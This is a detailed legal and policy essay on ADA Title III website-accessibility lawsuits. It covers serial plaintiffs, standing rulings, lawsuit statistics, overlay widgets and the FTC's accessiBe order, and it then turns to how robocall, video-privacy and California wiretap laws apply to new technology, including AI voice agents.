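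Congress tried to solve this with the fee-shifting rule. But judges set the fee at an ordinary hourly rate and do not raise it to reflect the risk of losing, so a lawyer who is paid that rate only in successful cases will earn less than one whose clients pay it win or lose.

In 2001 the Supreme Court made it harder for plaintiffs' lawyers to get paid. It held in *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* that a plaintiff cannot recover attorney's fees as the winning party if the defendant voluntarily fixes the problem before a judge rules. A business facing a strong claim can therefore build the ramp and avoid paying the plaintiff's lawyer.

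Bagenstos concluded that most lawyers who stay in the field will be specialists who can reuse their work, and a few will be committed to the cause. Both kinds file many similar suits. They also sue without warning, because a warning letter gives the business time to fix the problem and avoid paying the lawyer's fee. Judges and legislators then see abuse and restrict remedies further, which makes the remaining suits look worse.

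The reasoning fits websites well, but a website defendant has a harder time persuading a judge that the problem is gone for good because, unlike a ramp, a site can break with its next update. A defendant can do it only with years of records, as the sunglasses company did.

California offers a rough check on the theory. Fixing the problem doesn't end a claim for damages, so Bagenstos expected that allowing damages would remove the reason to sue without notice. Californians have long been able to claim damages, yet in 2025 the state still had more federal Title III suits than any other, 3,252. That total doesn't show how many plaintiffs sent a warning first, but it suggests that adding a few thousand dollars in damages will not reduce the number of suits. Bagenstos thought it would take about $50,000 to $100,000 in damages to attract lawyers who work for a share of the winnings.

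### The count

The most useful figures come from Seyfarth Shaw, which defends businesses in these cases. To count website suits, Launey and Vu search a court news service's records for keywords, then read thousands of entries by hand to remove suits that only mention a website. Their count covers only federal suits and may miss some. Seyfarth's *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025* gives the totals for all Title III suits, including those over parking spaces and doorways. The firm compiles those totals from the federal courts' disability category, leaving out suits against governments.

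| Year | Website suits, all federal courts | In New York | In Florida | All Title III suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 | 335 | 325 | 7,663 |
| 2018 | 2,258 | 1,564 | 576 | 10,163 |
| 2019 | 2,256 | 1,358 | 529 | 11,053 |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 1,694 | 302 | 10,982 |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 2,074 | 185 | 11,452 |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 2,560 | 310 | 8,694 |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 2,152 | 385 | 8,227 |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 1,564 | 470 | 8,800 |
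| 2025 | 3,117 | 1,021 | 961 | 8,667 |

Website suits made up 36 percent of the 2025 total. Illinois had the third most, with 585, followed by Minnesota with 162. California, which leads the country in suits over physical premises, had only four website suits.

The number of filings follows lawyers' activity more closely than changes in websites. Mondaq's *Federal Court Website Accessibility Lawsuit Filings Continue to Decrease in 2024* lists among the reasons for that year's drop that some high-volume lawyers had become less active and that more businesses were taking accessibility seriously. When filings rose again in 2025, Launey and Vu pointed to lawyers who were new to the field. Illinois climbed the list of states by filings because some of New York's most prolific firms appear to have moved their work there.

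In the first half of 2026, plaintiffs filed 5,006 Title III suits of all kinds, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) think the full-year total could pass 10,000 for the first time since 2021. One firm, Equal Access Law Group, filed 336 of the 505 suits in Illinois, and another firm filed 121 of the 124 in Minnesota.

### Repeat plaintiffs and small defendants

Accessibility.com, a company that tracks website suits, found 160 new federal suits in October 2026. Its *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) examines 92 of them closely. Repeat plaintiffs brought 97 percent, and one firm, Gottlieb & Associates, filed 34 percent, down from 55 percent in September. Plaintiffs demanded compensatory damages in two thirds of the complaints.

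Other counts also show that a few law firms file many of the suits. The company's *2024 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* (2025) covers 1,202 suits, far fewer than Seyfarth found, and attributes 62 percent of them to five law firms. Judge Jesse Furman noted in *Castro v. Outdoorsmans Resale, Inc.* (2024) that one lawyer had filed 349 suits in the federal court in Manhattan in two years, all or nearly all over websites. Barclay Damon's *Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) identifies another firm that filed about 600 similar suits across New York.

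Nobody seems to have systematically measured the size of the defendants. A second alert, Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026), describes the targets as mainly small businesses. According to Magliery, this is because most large companies have already improved their sites, which leaves smaller ones as easier targets. Small firms are also less likely to have a record of working on accessibility. A settlement does not always end the matter, since 48 percent of the 2024 suits in Accessibility.com's collection were against companies that had been sued before.

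### Does the plaintiff really want the product?

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff needs a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In disability cases, judges in New York also look for a real intention to return. This requirement has become the main obstacle to serial suits there.

The change began with suits over gift cards. From late 2019, repeat plaintiffs filed more than 200 nearly identical suits in New York against retailers whose gift cards had no Braille, according to Egan and Vu, also of Seyfarth. Four of the suits reached the Second Circuit, which upheld their dismissal in *Calcano v. Swarovski* (2022) because "conclusory, boilerplate allegations" could not establish standing. The same court ruled that year against a "tester", a person who checks businesses for violations without necessarily wanting to buy anything. He had looked at a hotel's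 website but had no plans to travel, according to Barclay Damon's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuits*.

Trial judges have since begun to question plaintiffs' stories. In *Fernandez v. Cuddle Clones, LLC* (2026), Jacqueline Fernandez, the plaintiff in the supplement case, said she had wanted a toy to help her bond with her dog. Cuddle Clones sells custom plush replicas of people's pets for $229 to $379, and its chief executive swore that it does not sell pet toys. Judge Jeannette Vargas searched the court's records and found at least 57 website suits by Fernandez. Twenty-two of them arose from a four-day period in which she had supposedly also tried to buy running shoes, laptops, a wedding figurine and a solar generator.

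Vargas did not treat the volume of suits as a fault in itself and allowed that Fernandez might be sincere. But she ordered the parties to gather evidence on whether Fernandez had truly meant to buy the plush toy, and set a hearing on the question. Egan and Vu (2025) describe a similar order in another of her cases.

Other judges are more lenient. In *Riley v. Baggu Corporation*, the judge found that a serial plaintiff had alleged enough to proceed, and quoted an earlier ruling that the specific facts in formulaic complaints are still presumed true. That seems the better approach at the start of a case. A blind person who meets the same broken checkout on twenty sites has a grievance against each, and the complaints will naturally look alike. A hearing like the one Vargas ordered is a fair way to find out whether the person visited the sites at all, though it makes each small case more expensive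 for both sides.

In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court left open whether testers have standing to sue. Deborah Laufer, who had filed about 600 suits against hotels whose booking sites lacked accessibility information, sued over a hotel in Maine where she never planned to stay. She dropped her claim while the case was before the Court, and all nine justices agreed that it was moot. Justice Thomas would have gone further and held that she had no standing because no right of her own was at stake. According to JD Supra, hotels in the First, Fourth and Eleventh Circuits remain exposed to suits by testers. Justice Barrett acknowledged in the majority opinion that such hotels might settle because they would see little point in challenging their own circuit's precedent.

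### State courts and AI-written complaints

Some plaintiffs have filed elsewhere because federal judges have become stricter. Website suits in New York's federal courts fell by 60 percent between 2022 and 2025. Huynh (2026), in *NY Judge Questions Plaintiff's Pet Plushie Purchase Tale*, attributes part of the drop to plaintiffs filing in New York's state courts, where the standing test is easier to meet.

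Federal dismissals often leave that route open. The judge in the sunglasses case dismissed the federal claim but declined to rule on the city claim, so the plaintiff could try again in state court. National Law Review's *ADA Website Accessibility Claim Dismissed as Moot Based on Retailer's Remediation Efforts* (2026) predicts that the company's repairs will count against him there too. Federal judges in California now often refuse to hear state damages claims attached to Title III suits, so many plaintiffs now file in state court. Seyfarth's federal count therefore misses a growing share of cases, and a drop in it may only mean that plaintiffs have moved to state court.

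Plaintiffs are also starting to sue without lawyers. Vu counted 1,774 federal Title III suits by people representing themselves in 2024 and 1,867 in the first nine months of 2025, a 40 percent rise in the monthly average. That would be about a fifth of all Title III suits in 2024 and more than a quarter in 2025. Vu believes most of the self-represented plaintiffs her firm meets use AI tools. She infers this from citations to cases that do not exist and from long briefs that arrive faster than anyone could type them. According to Seyfarth's *Minh Vu Discusses the Rise of AI-Driven Pro Se Litigation* (2026), she told Bloomberg Law in March 2026 that some opponents replied to her firm's filings within an hour.

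The pressure to settle comes from the defendant's own legal bill, which grows with every filing it has to answer. The fee rules that Bagenstos described do not drive these cases, since a plaintiff with no lawyer has no lawyer's fee to collect. Some judges have punished plaintiffs for misusing AI, and one in Ohio bans it from court documents altogether. A ban would also hurt people with good claims who cannot find a lawyer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) advises businesses not to assume that a claim lacks merit just because AI helped write it.

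### One large settlement

Juan Alcazar, who is blind, sued the clothing retailer Fashion Nova in 2020 on behalf of a nationwide class and a California class. Five years later, in a rare public settlement, the company agreed to pay $5.15 million. The plaintiff's lawyers asked for $1,287,500 in fees and $1,235,259 for their costs, the settlement's administrator was to get $200,000, and Alcazar was to get $1,000. About $2.43 million would remain for Californians who filed claims. Class members in other states would get no money, but the company promised to bring its site into "substantial conformance" with WCAG 2.1.

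In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice urged the judge to reject the Fashion Nova settlement. The department objected that nobody had to check whether the company kept its promise. The settlement let the plaintiff's lawyers audit the site at their own expense, but they appeared to have let that option lapse. An expert hired by the department found that blind people would also have trouble using the website for claiming their money. The plaintiff's lawyers had filed more than 500 such suits, most of which ended in undisclosed individual settlements.

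These are good objections to this settlement, and the department pointed to better ones. Two Pennsylvania class settlements required the companies to train staff, hire an accessibility consultant and report every year.

### Private enforcement and its critics

Disability advocates reply that Congress intended private suits to enforce the Act. The Regulatory Review's *Debunking Disability Enforcement Myths* (2021) points out that Title III lets people sue without first complaining to an agency and makes losing defendants pay the plaintiffs' lawyers, and that lawmakers had relied on private suits in the same way to end racial segregation in hotels and restaurants. It argues that the Act is enforced too little and that public suspicion of the plaintiffs makes this worse. Public Citizen's *Acheson Hotels LLC v. Laufer* defends testers on the narrower ground that if the law entitles a disabled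 person to information about a hotel, withholding it is itself an injury.

Business groups view these suits as a way to make money from settlements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* describes a brief in that case opposing "abusive" claims by testers who had suffered no injury. Koya (2026) cites research by the Chamber's legal reform institute, which found that plaintiffs who file at least eight suits a year brought more than 80 percent of the disability suits from 2009 to 2023. That figure fits the other evidence on repeat plaintiffs, but it does not show that the suits were unfounded.

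Bagenstos's answer was that even the critics who testified to Congress in 2000 conceded that most of the businesses had broken the law. One defense lawyer said he had to tell clients that they were not in compliance. The critics' concession is harder to extend to websites. An inspector can measure a doorway, but the errors a scanner lists on a website may not stop a blind customer from buying something. In the sunglasses case they apparently did not, but so few defendants contest these suits that nobody knows how often that happens.

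Some advocates share part of the complaint. Lainey Feingold helped negotiate the first web accessibility agreement in the United States. In *5.15 Million Dollar Settlement in California Web Accessibility Class Action* (2025), she calls lawsuits a critical part of enforcement, but she believes that too many lawyers now care more about fees than about lasting access. She also believes that frightened companies will pay these lawyers off or buy a quick fix such as an accessibility widget. She blames Fashion Nova too, which could have spent the money on its website instead of on five years of litigation.

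Business groups have often asked for a notice period. The ADA Notification Act, introduced in four successive Congresses up to 2005, would have given a business 90 days to fix a problem before anyone could sue. Bagenstos thought that such a rule on its own would end most enforcement, because no lawyer would get paid for sending the notice. He was willing to accept it if Congress also let lawyers recover fees when their notices led to repairs, or let plaintiffs recover damages. That compromise would address the fairest complaint on each side, since a small shop could fix its site before facing a suit and a blind customer could still find a lawyer. According to Barclay Damon, neither Congress nor the states had passed a law to curb website suits by February 2026. Launey and Vu consider major federal changes highly unlikely.

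## What the lawsuits changed in how websites are built

Plaintiffs have filed more than 2,000 website suits a year in federal court since 2018, which is long enough for an effect on websites to show. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, publishes the main yearly measurement of website accessibility, and its results have barely changed.

### A million home pages a year

Each year WebAIM scans the home pages of the million most popular websites. Its scanner, WAVE, loads each page with its scripts running and checks for errors that almost certainly violate WCAG at level A or AA. WebAIM (2025) found at least one such error on 94.8 percent of the pages, and an average of 51 per page. Six types accounted for 96 percent of the errors: low-contrast text, images without descriptions, unlabeled form fields, empty links, empty buttons and pages that do not declare their language.

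Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, sets out the share of home pages with detectable failures since the survey began.

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

The improvement over seven years is less than two percentage points, and Ott thinks a statistician would probably treat the 2026 rise as normal variation. Errors per page fell from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, then rose to 56.1 in 2026. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* concludes that the web is less accessible than it was a year ago.

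That conclusion depends partly on how errors are counted. The average page grew from 1,257 elements (headings, images, buttons and so on) in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*. The error rate therefore fell slightly, from about 4.1 to 3.9 per 100 elements. WebAIM distrusts this measure because a developer can lower the rate by adding harmless code. The average page still has five more possible obstacles for disabled visitors than a year earlier.

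The averages also don't show that, in the years up to 2025, both the share of pages with few errors and the number of pages with very many grew. Some site owners were evidently improving their sites while others let theirs get worse.

### What a scanner misses

WAVE can detect when an image has no description, but not when the description is wrong. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, filed a complaint against a company that sold automatic repairs. The complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, describes a site whose pictures of filet mignon and bison carried labels such as "gluten-free item". It also describes sites where a customer using a keyboard could not change the month in a reservation form, or could not get out of the search box. It takes a person to find most problems like these.

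HTTP Archive (2025), which runs a different scanner on 17 million sites a month, cites a British government comparison in which every popular tool found fewer than half of the errors. WebAIM also scans only home pages, so its survey leaves out checkout pages, where shoppers complete or abandon their purchases.

Scanners also overstate some problems. In WebAIM's 2025 count, low-contrast text made up 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average page. It is an obstacle for people with weak eyesight, but blind people bring most of the suits, and a screen reader reads text aloud whatever its color.

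### Did the suits cause any of it?

Even a perfect measure of usability would not show the effect of the suits. If each of the 3,117 federal website suits filed in 2025 had led to the complete repair of a different home page on WebAIM's list, the failure rate would have dropped by about 0.3 percentage points, less than it usually changes from year to year. A larger effect would have to come from businesses that repair their sites because they see others being sued.

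The survey also has no comparison group. It covers the whole world, only about half of its pages are in English, and web design changed a good deal over the period. English-language pages averaged 39.8 errors in 2025, compared with 51 for all pages. American lawsuits may have contributed to the difference, but so may other factors, such as bigger budgets.

A better method is to compare organizations that were sued with similar ones that were not. Researchers did this for AOL, Southwest Airlines, Priceline, MARTA (the Atlanta transit authority) and the accessories chain Claire's. They scored the accessibility of archived copies of each site from the years around its lawsuit, then did the same for an unsued organization of similar size in the same industry and for a random group of sites. The evidence that lawsuits improve accessibility was stronger for MARTA, Southwest and Priceline than for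 AOL and Claire's.

Southwest is the most interesting of the five because it won its case in 2002. If the suit did lead Southwest to improve its site, it did so without a court order, perhaps because of bad publicity or fear of another suit. But five organizations picked for convenience are weak evidence for any conclusion, especially about the small shops that now receive many of the complaints, since all five were large and well known.

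### Where the pressure falls

Lawsuits probably pushed some big companies to make their websites more accessible. The incentives, which are uneven in at least five ways, help explain why lawsuits have done so little for the rest of the web.

The chance of being sued varies by state, and the plaintiff's state usually matters more than the defendant's. According to UsableNet's *2024 ADA Report Digital Accessibility Lawsuits* (2024), a business needs only customers in New York to face a suit there. An online-only shop in California that ships to Brooklyn gets little protection from California's favorable rulings. A restaurant with only local customers, in a state where few plaintiffs' firms work, is fairly unlikely to be sued.

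A company's size matters too, though people in the field disagree about how it affects the risk of being sued. John Magliery, the defense lawyer UsableNet interviewed, thinks smaller companies face a growing share of claims. Level Access, which sells accessibility services, finds that small firms are sued about as often as large ones. A large retailer can spread the cost of repairs over millions of orders and probably has developers on staff. A florist with five employees has neither advantage, so paying off the plaintiff looks cheaper than repairing the site.

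Plaintiffs mostly sue over defects that a scanner can find. An owner who wants to avoid a suit will therefore start with whatever the free scanners flag, which may be pale text in the footer, and leave a broken checkout for later. Magliery advises clients to fix the scanner's findings and also to make sure that disabled customers can view a product, add it to the cart and pay. Only fixing the scanner's findings makes a company less visible to a plaintiffs' firm choosing targets.

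A company can also spend far more on a settlement fund than on repairing its site. In the Fashion Nova case, the plaintiff's lawyers estimated that the promised improvements would cost about $60,000 at first and up to $42,000 a year afterward, while the settlement fund was $5.15 million. According to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny of ADA Website Accessibility Compliance Efforts*, the plaintiff defended the deal against the Justice Department's objections, and the judge set an evidentiary hearing. Smaller settlements often lead to a single round of fixes that the next redesign undoes. Of the 444 businesses in UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) for March 2026, 135 had already faced a digital accessibility suit.

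Finally, plaintiffs sue the owner of the site and usually not the maker of its template or platform. A software supplier does not easily fit Title III's wording, as GoDaddy's win in August 2026 showed. Yet many of the defects come from suppliers. In WebAIM's 2025 sample, home pages averaged 69.6 errors on the shopping platform Shopify, 75.6 on WooCommerce and 85.4 on Magento, compared with 28.4 for pages made with the site builder Webflow. Shops have busier pages, so the platforms don't account for the whole gap. But the sample included 28,181 Shopify pages, and one improvement to a popular template could reach more shops than a year of lawsuits.

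*Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications* (2024) found at least one accessibility violation in the ads on nearly 75 percent of the websites it covered. The sites' developers could not repair these violations because advertising networks show different ads to different visitors.

### The one-line fix

Small businesses wanted something cheaper than repairing their sites, and several companies offered them overlay widgets. An owner adds a widget by pasting a line of code into the site. It runs in the visitor's browser and changes the page there, for example by enlarging the text, raising the contrast or supplying missing labels, but it leaves the site's own code unchanged.

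The Israeli company accessiBe has sold a widget called accessWidget since 2019. It advertised that the widget's line of code would immediately satisfy 30 percent of WCAG's requirements, and that AI would meet the other 70 percent within 48 hours. The software would then rescan the site every day. Most customers paid $490 a year.

The FTC accused accessiBe of making false or unsupported claims. Manual testing found failures on sites that used accessiBe's widget in banking, medicine, real estate and many other fields. On one site a screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button, and on others it did not indicate that an item had been added to the shopping cart. The FTC alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked. It also alleged that the company paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including one that cost $1,900.

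accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made the order final in April 2025. The company may no longer claim that its automated products can make any site meet WCAG, or keep it there, unless it has evidence. Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* adds that the order lasts 20 years and requires annual compliance reports. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on the allegations. The order restricts what accessiBe says about the widget and leaves it free to keep selling it.

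Websites with accessibility widgets still get sued. UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024* counted 700 suits in 2023 against sites that had a widget, out of about 4,600. In March 2026 the figure was 114 out of 444, or about a quarter. UsableNet sells a competing kind of service. Its counts do not show that a widget raises the risk of a suit, since nobody knows what share of the potential targets that were not sued had one.

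Some of the disappointed customers have sued the vendors. BloomsyBox, an online florist, subscribed to a UserWay widget in July 2023, and a blind customer sued the florist that December. BloomsyBox responded with a class action against UserWay in Delaware. In February 2026 a magistrate judge recommended letting the florist pursue claims of consumer fraud and negligent misrepresentation, according to LFLegal's *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025, since updated).

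Three accessiBe customers (a skin clinic, a music shop and a maker of protective gear) brought a similar case in New York. They had also relied on the company's promise of legal support. According to Silktide, when plaintiffs sued them, accessiBe sent a report declaring their sites compliant and referred them to lawyers they would have to pay themselves. In March 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed most of their claims against accessiBe, partly because New York's consumer protection law did not cover sales to businesses, but he let the contract claim continue. accessiBe's terms limited its liability to six months of fees or $50, whichever was greater. Under New York law, a company cannot use such a nominal cap to avoid responsibility for its own gross negligence, and the allegation about the internal testers made gross negligence plausible.

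Customers' claims against their suppliers may turn out to be the most useful legal pressure, because a single supplier can have many thousands of customers. But these claims depend on what the supplier promised. Customers have no such claim against a platform that sells an inaccessible template and says nothing about accessibility.

In at least one case on the other side, *Erkan v. Hidalgo*, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit against a plastic surgeon and included "the site's use of an accessibility widget" among the reasons to expect no further trouble. The widget's vendor, accessiBe, presents this as a vindication in *A court's landmark ruling affirmed accessWidget's role in advancing accessibility*. But it also reports that the surgeon's site got better image descriptions, clearer navigation labels and an improved menu, so it is hard to say how much the widget contributed to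 the ruling.

### When the paperwork wins

Businesses have a better defense if they do real accessibility work and can prove it. Moscot, the sunglasses company that won dismissal in March 2026, relied on records from its consultant, Level Access. After the complaint arrived, the consultant tested the site with the same screen reader and operating system as the plaintiff, Clay Lee Jones, and found nothing that would have stopped him from buying the glasses. Moscot gave the court the test report, its contract with the consultant and a sworn statement about its plans. Oetken (2026), in *Jones v. Moscot.com*, contrasted Jones's lack of evidence with two earlier cases in which the plaintiff offered some and the defendant's motion failed.

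Kroger, the supermarket chain, had earlier won in the same court by fixing everything the plaintiff complained of. Steptoe's *Judge Failla Concludes That Kroger's Updated Website Moots ADA Lawsuit over Accessibility* describes it as one of the rare cases in which this defense was compelling. Judges want more than the company's word. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Fixing Your Website Can Moot ADA Website Accessibility Lawsuits* mentions a retailer that lost because it only asserted that its site complied. In another case, against the clothing company Bonobos, the judge looked at the website and found at least one remaining barrier.

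Egan (2026) writes that some clients ask why they should work on their sites when someone will probably sue them anyway. He answers that the work serves customers and also helps in court. This is good advice, but defending a case is expensive. Moscot's case took exactly a year from complaint to dismissal and needed a lawyer, a consultant and many exhibits. Settling would very likely have been cheaper. Paying for a defense makes more sense as a way to discourage future plaintiffs, which is most valuable to a company that expects several.

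### A small shop does the sums

Suppose the owner of a small online clothing shop is planning for the next five years. The figures are illustrative, except for the price of the widget, which is what accessiBe charged. The shop faces a 10 percent chance of a suit each year, which is far too high for an average business but might be right for one in a heavily targeted trade. Each suit costs $8,000, of which $5,000 is the settlement and $3,000 pays a lawyer to negotiate it. Proper repairs cost $6,000 in the first year and $1,000 in each of the next four, and they cut the yearly chance of a suit to 2 percent.

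| Choice | Spending on the site | Expected cost of suits | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Widget, if it prevents every suit | $2,450 | $0 | $2,450 |
| Widget, if it prevents none | $2,450 | $4,000 | $6,450 |
| Proper repairs | $10,000 | $800 | $10,800 |

The repairs are the worst choice financially and would break even only if the chance of a suit were about 27 percent a year. The widget looks best to an owner who believes the advertising, while an owner who doesn't will do nothing. At a more realistic 2 percent chance of a suit, doing nothing costs $800, which is cheaper than even a perfect widget.

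UsableNet tells businesses that once a demand letter arrives, any way of resolving it costs more than repairs would have. Even if that is true, it may not persuade an owner, who has to decide on repairs before knowing whether a letter will come. The example leaves out the sales that an accessible shop would gain, which might change the answer for some businesses. Most owners probably don't know how large those sales would be.

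A safe harbor, a rule that protects a shop from suits once it has made specified repairs, would not be enough by itself, because it would remove only the last $800 of the owner's risk and the repairs would still cost $10,000. It could do much more if combined with a clear technical standard, because a platform would know exactly what to build and could spread the cost over all its customers. If the platform charged an extra $300 a year for a template that met the standard, and the law protected shops that used it, the owner would pay $1,500 over five years, less than for any other choice in the table. The standard would have to cover things a blind customer needs to do, such as paying, because otherwise a shop could qualify just by passing a scan.

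Large enough damages would also make repairs cheaper than doing nothing. If a suit cost $50,000, doing nothing would cost an expected $25,000 and repairs $15,000. But a $490 widget would become more appealing too, so higher stakes without a clear standard could send many frightened owners to another company like accessiBe.

Some evidence suggests that a binding standard helps. A separate law, the Rehabilitation Act, requires federal agencies to meet WCAG at level AA. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, .gov home pages averaged 19.6 errors, while shopping sites, the main targets of the lawsuits, averaged 71.2. The comparison is rough, since a government home page has no product grid and few ads, and many .gov sites belong to states and towns whose deadlines for meeting WCAG had not yet arrived.

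States began trying versions of these ideas in 2026. Level Access lists three laws against abusive suits. Missouri gives a business 90 days after notice to fix its site. A plaintiff who continues after the repairs and loses must pay the business's legal fees. Utah presumes a suit is abusive if the business makes repairs within 90 days. Georgia lets a business sue a plaintiff who refuses to drop the case after the repairs. Under a notice rule like Missouri's, the owner in the example would still wait for a letter, but would then spend $6,000 on the site and nothing on a settlement. The effect of these laws is uncertain because many plaintiffs sue under the federal Act, which requires no notice.

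A Hawaii law applies WCAG 2.1 level AA to private businesses, in stages that depend on their size. Level Access calls it the first such requirement for the private sector. Hawaii is a small market, but a national shopping platform would probably find it easier to improve its templates for everyone than to keep a separate set for the state.

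## Telephone, video rental and wiretap laws applied to new technology

A forecast for AI agents based on Title III alone could mislead if Title III is unusual. Plaintiffs have also used laws about junk calls, video rental and wiretapping against companies whose technology did not exist when legislators wrote the laws. Unlike Title III, these laws set a fixed sum in damages for each violation.

### Robocalls and artificial voices

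Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, after telemarketers began using machines to call thousands of numbers. The act restricts advertising by fax and bars most calls to mobile phones made with an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the recipient has consented. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, and a judge can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly.

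Courts came to treat text messages as calls, which exposed any company that sends bulk texts to liability. Noah Duguid sued Facebook because it kept texting him about attempts to log in to an account he didn't have. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers to call "using a random or sequential number generator". Facebook said that it texted only numbers linked to accounts. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), all nine justices sided with Facebook. Justice Sotomayor's opinion held that an autodialer must use such a generator to either store or produce numbers, and noted that Duguid's reading would have covered almost every smartphone. Most companies text from customer lists, so the ruling put them outside the autodialer ban.

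The Act's ban on artificial voices applies more readily to AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that "artificial" voices include those generated by AI. Under that reading, a business needs people's consent before its AI agent calls their mobiles in a synthetic voice.

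The Supreme Court weakened such rulings a year later. McLaughlin Chiropractic had brought a class action against the drug distributor McKesson over faxed advertisements. The FCC then decided that the Act's phrase "telephone facsimile machine" did not include online fax services. According to the National Law Review, the trial judge felt bound by this order and threw out the claims over online faxes, which left twelve people, too few to continue as a class. Troutman reports that seven appeals courts had treated FCC orders as binding in the same way.

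In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial judges must interpret the Telephone Consumer Protection Act themselves, giving the FCC's view only "appropriate respect". Manatt's *McLaughlin v. McKesson* connects that phrase to *Loper Bright*. The decision helped a plaintiff, but Steptoe's *The Supreme Court Makes Clear That District Courts Are Not Bound* (2025) points out that some FCC orders had greatly expanded the Act's reach, and defendants can now challenge those orders.

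A company sued over an AI voice can therefore argue that the FCC was wrong. It might say that Congress had recorded messages in mind, not software that listens and replies. That argument looks weak, because the ordinary meaning of "artificial" covers a synthetic voice even without the FCC's interpretation.

### Robert Bork's video rentals

In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a story based on a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The Act forbids a "video tape service provider" to disclose, without a consumer's consent, what that consumer watched, and it lets the consumer sue for $2,500.

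The Video Privacy Protection Act's definition of a provider includes businesses that deliver video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal judge in California held, in a case against Hulu, that streamed video could qualify. Plaintiffs later used the Act to sue over tracking pixels, pieces of code that send data about a visitor's actions on a web page to another company, often Facebook's parent, Meta. Balls & Strikes' *The Supreme Court's Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026) cites a study that found Meta's pixel on the sites of more than half the companies in the S&P 500.

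Michael Salazar signed up for the free newsletter of 247Sports, a sports news site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. He says a pixel sent Facebook the title of each video along with his Facebook ID. The Act protects a "subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider, and appeals courts disagree over whether signing up for a newsletter is enough. Two have said it is, one of them in Salazar's suit against the National Basketball Association. Two others, including the Sixth Circuit in the Paramount case, have said the subscription must be for video.

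Plaintiffs who win on that point can still lose over what information the Act covers. The Second Circuit, which had ruled for Salazar against the NBA, held in *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025) that the Act covers only information that would let an ordinary person identify what someone watched. A Facebook ID inside a string of code usually would not let an ordinary person do that.

The Supreme Court heard the Paramount case on October 14, 2026, and had not decided it by late November. Reporters disagreed about which way the justices were leaning. Mark (2026), in *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*, thought they were skeptical of Salazar, while Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected them to side with him but perhaps limit such suits.

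The questions were surprising from a Court with a textualist majority. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether the Court had to consider the law's general purpose first. Justice Alito observed that Congress had based the law on 1980s technology. In *Yeskey*, the prison boot camp case, the Court had dismissed a similar point about what Congress foresaw. Justice Kavanaugh called the Court textualist "but usually not a literalist Court" and worried that every business with a video on its website would be exposed to liability. Judges who accept that an old text can cover new things may still hesitate when the result would make a very common business practice unlawful.

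Justice Kagan thought the statute "relatively clear" and the burden small. Paramount could ask for consent, she said, or stop selling people's private information.

### An AI voice that takes pizza orders

California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967 to stop wiretapping and eavesdropping. Violations are crimes, and victims can sue for $5,000 per violation. Section 631(a) bans tapping a phone line "by means of any machine, instrument, or contrivance, or in any other manner". It also bans reading or learning the contents of a communication "in transit" without the consent of everyone involved, and using information obtained in these ways.

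A person cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation, so liability for eavesdropping depends largely on who counts as a party to it. California courts found no violation when a man recorded his own call, but they did when a woman had someone else secretly listen to her call with her ex-husband. An AI voice assistant supplied by an outside company resembles both the man's recording device and the hidden listener.

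When Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, an AI system run by ConverseNow thanked her for calling Domino's and took her name, address and card number. ConverseNow takes orders for more than a thousand restaurants. Taylor sued the company, and in *Eliza Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case.

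Judges had developed two tests for such suppliers. Under the extension test, a supplier that only records and stores conversations for its client is a tool, like a tape recorder. Under the capability test, a supplier is an outsider if it could use the conversations for its own purposes. The judge in Taylor's case chose the capability test. The argument for it is that Section 631(a) separately punishes the use of intercepted information, and that ban would be pointless if the eavesdropping clause also required use.

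The test's weakness is that many cloud suppliers could use their clients' data for their own purposes, whether or not they ever do. Taylor's case would probably have survived under either test, because ConverseNow stated on its website and in its privacy policy that it used calls to improve its products.

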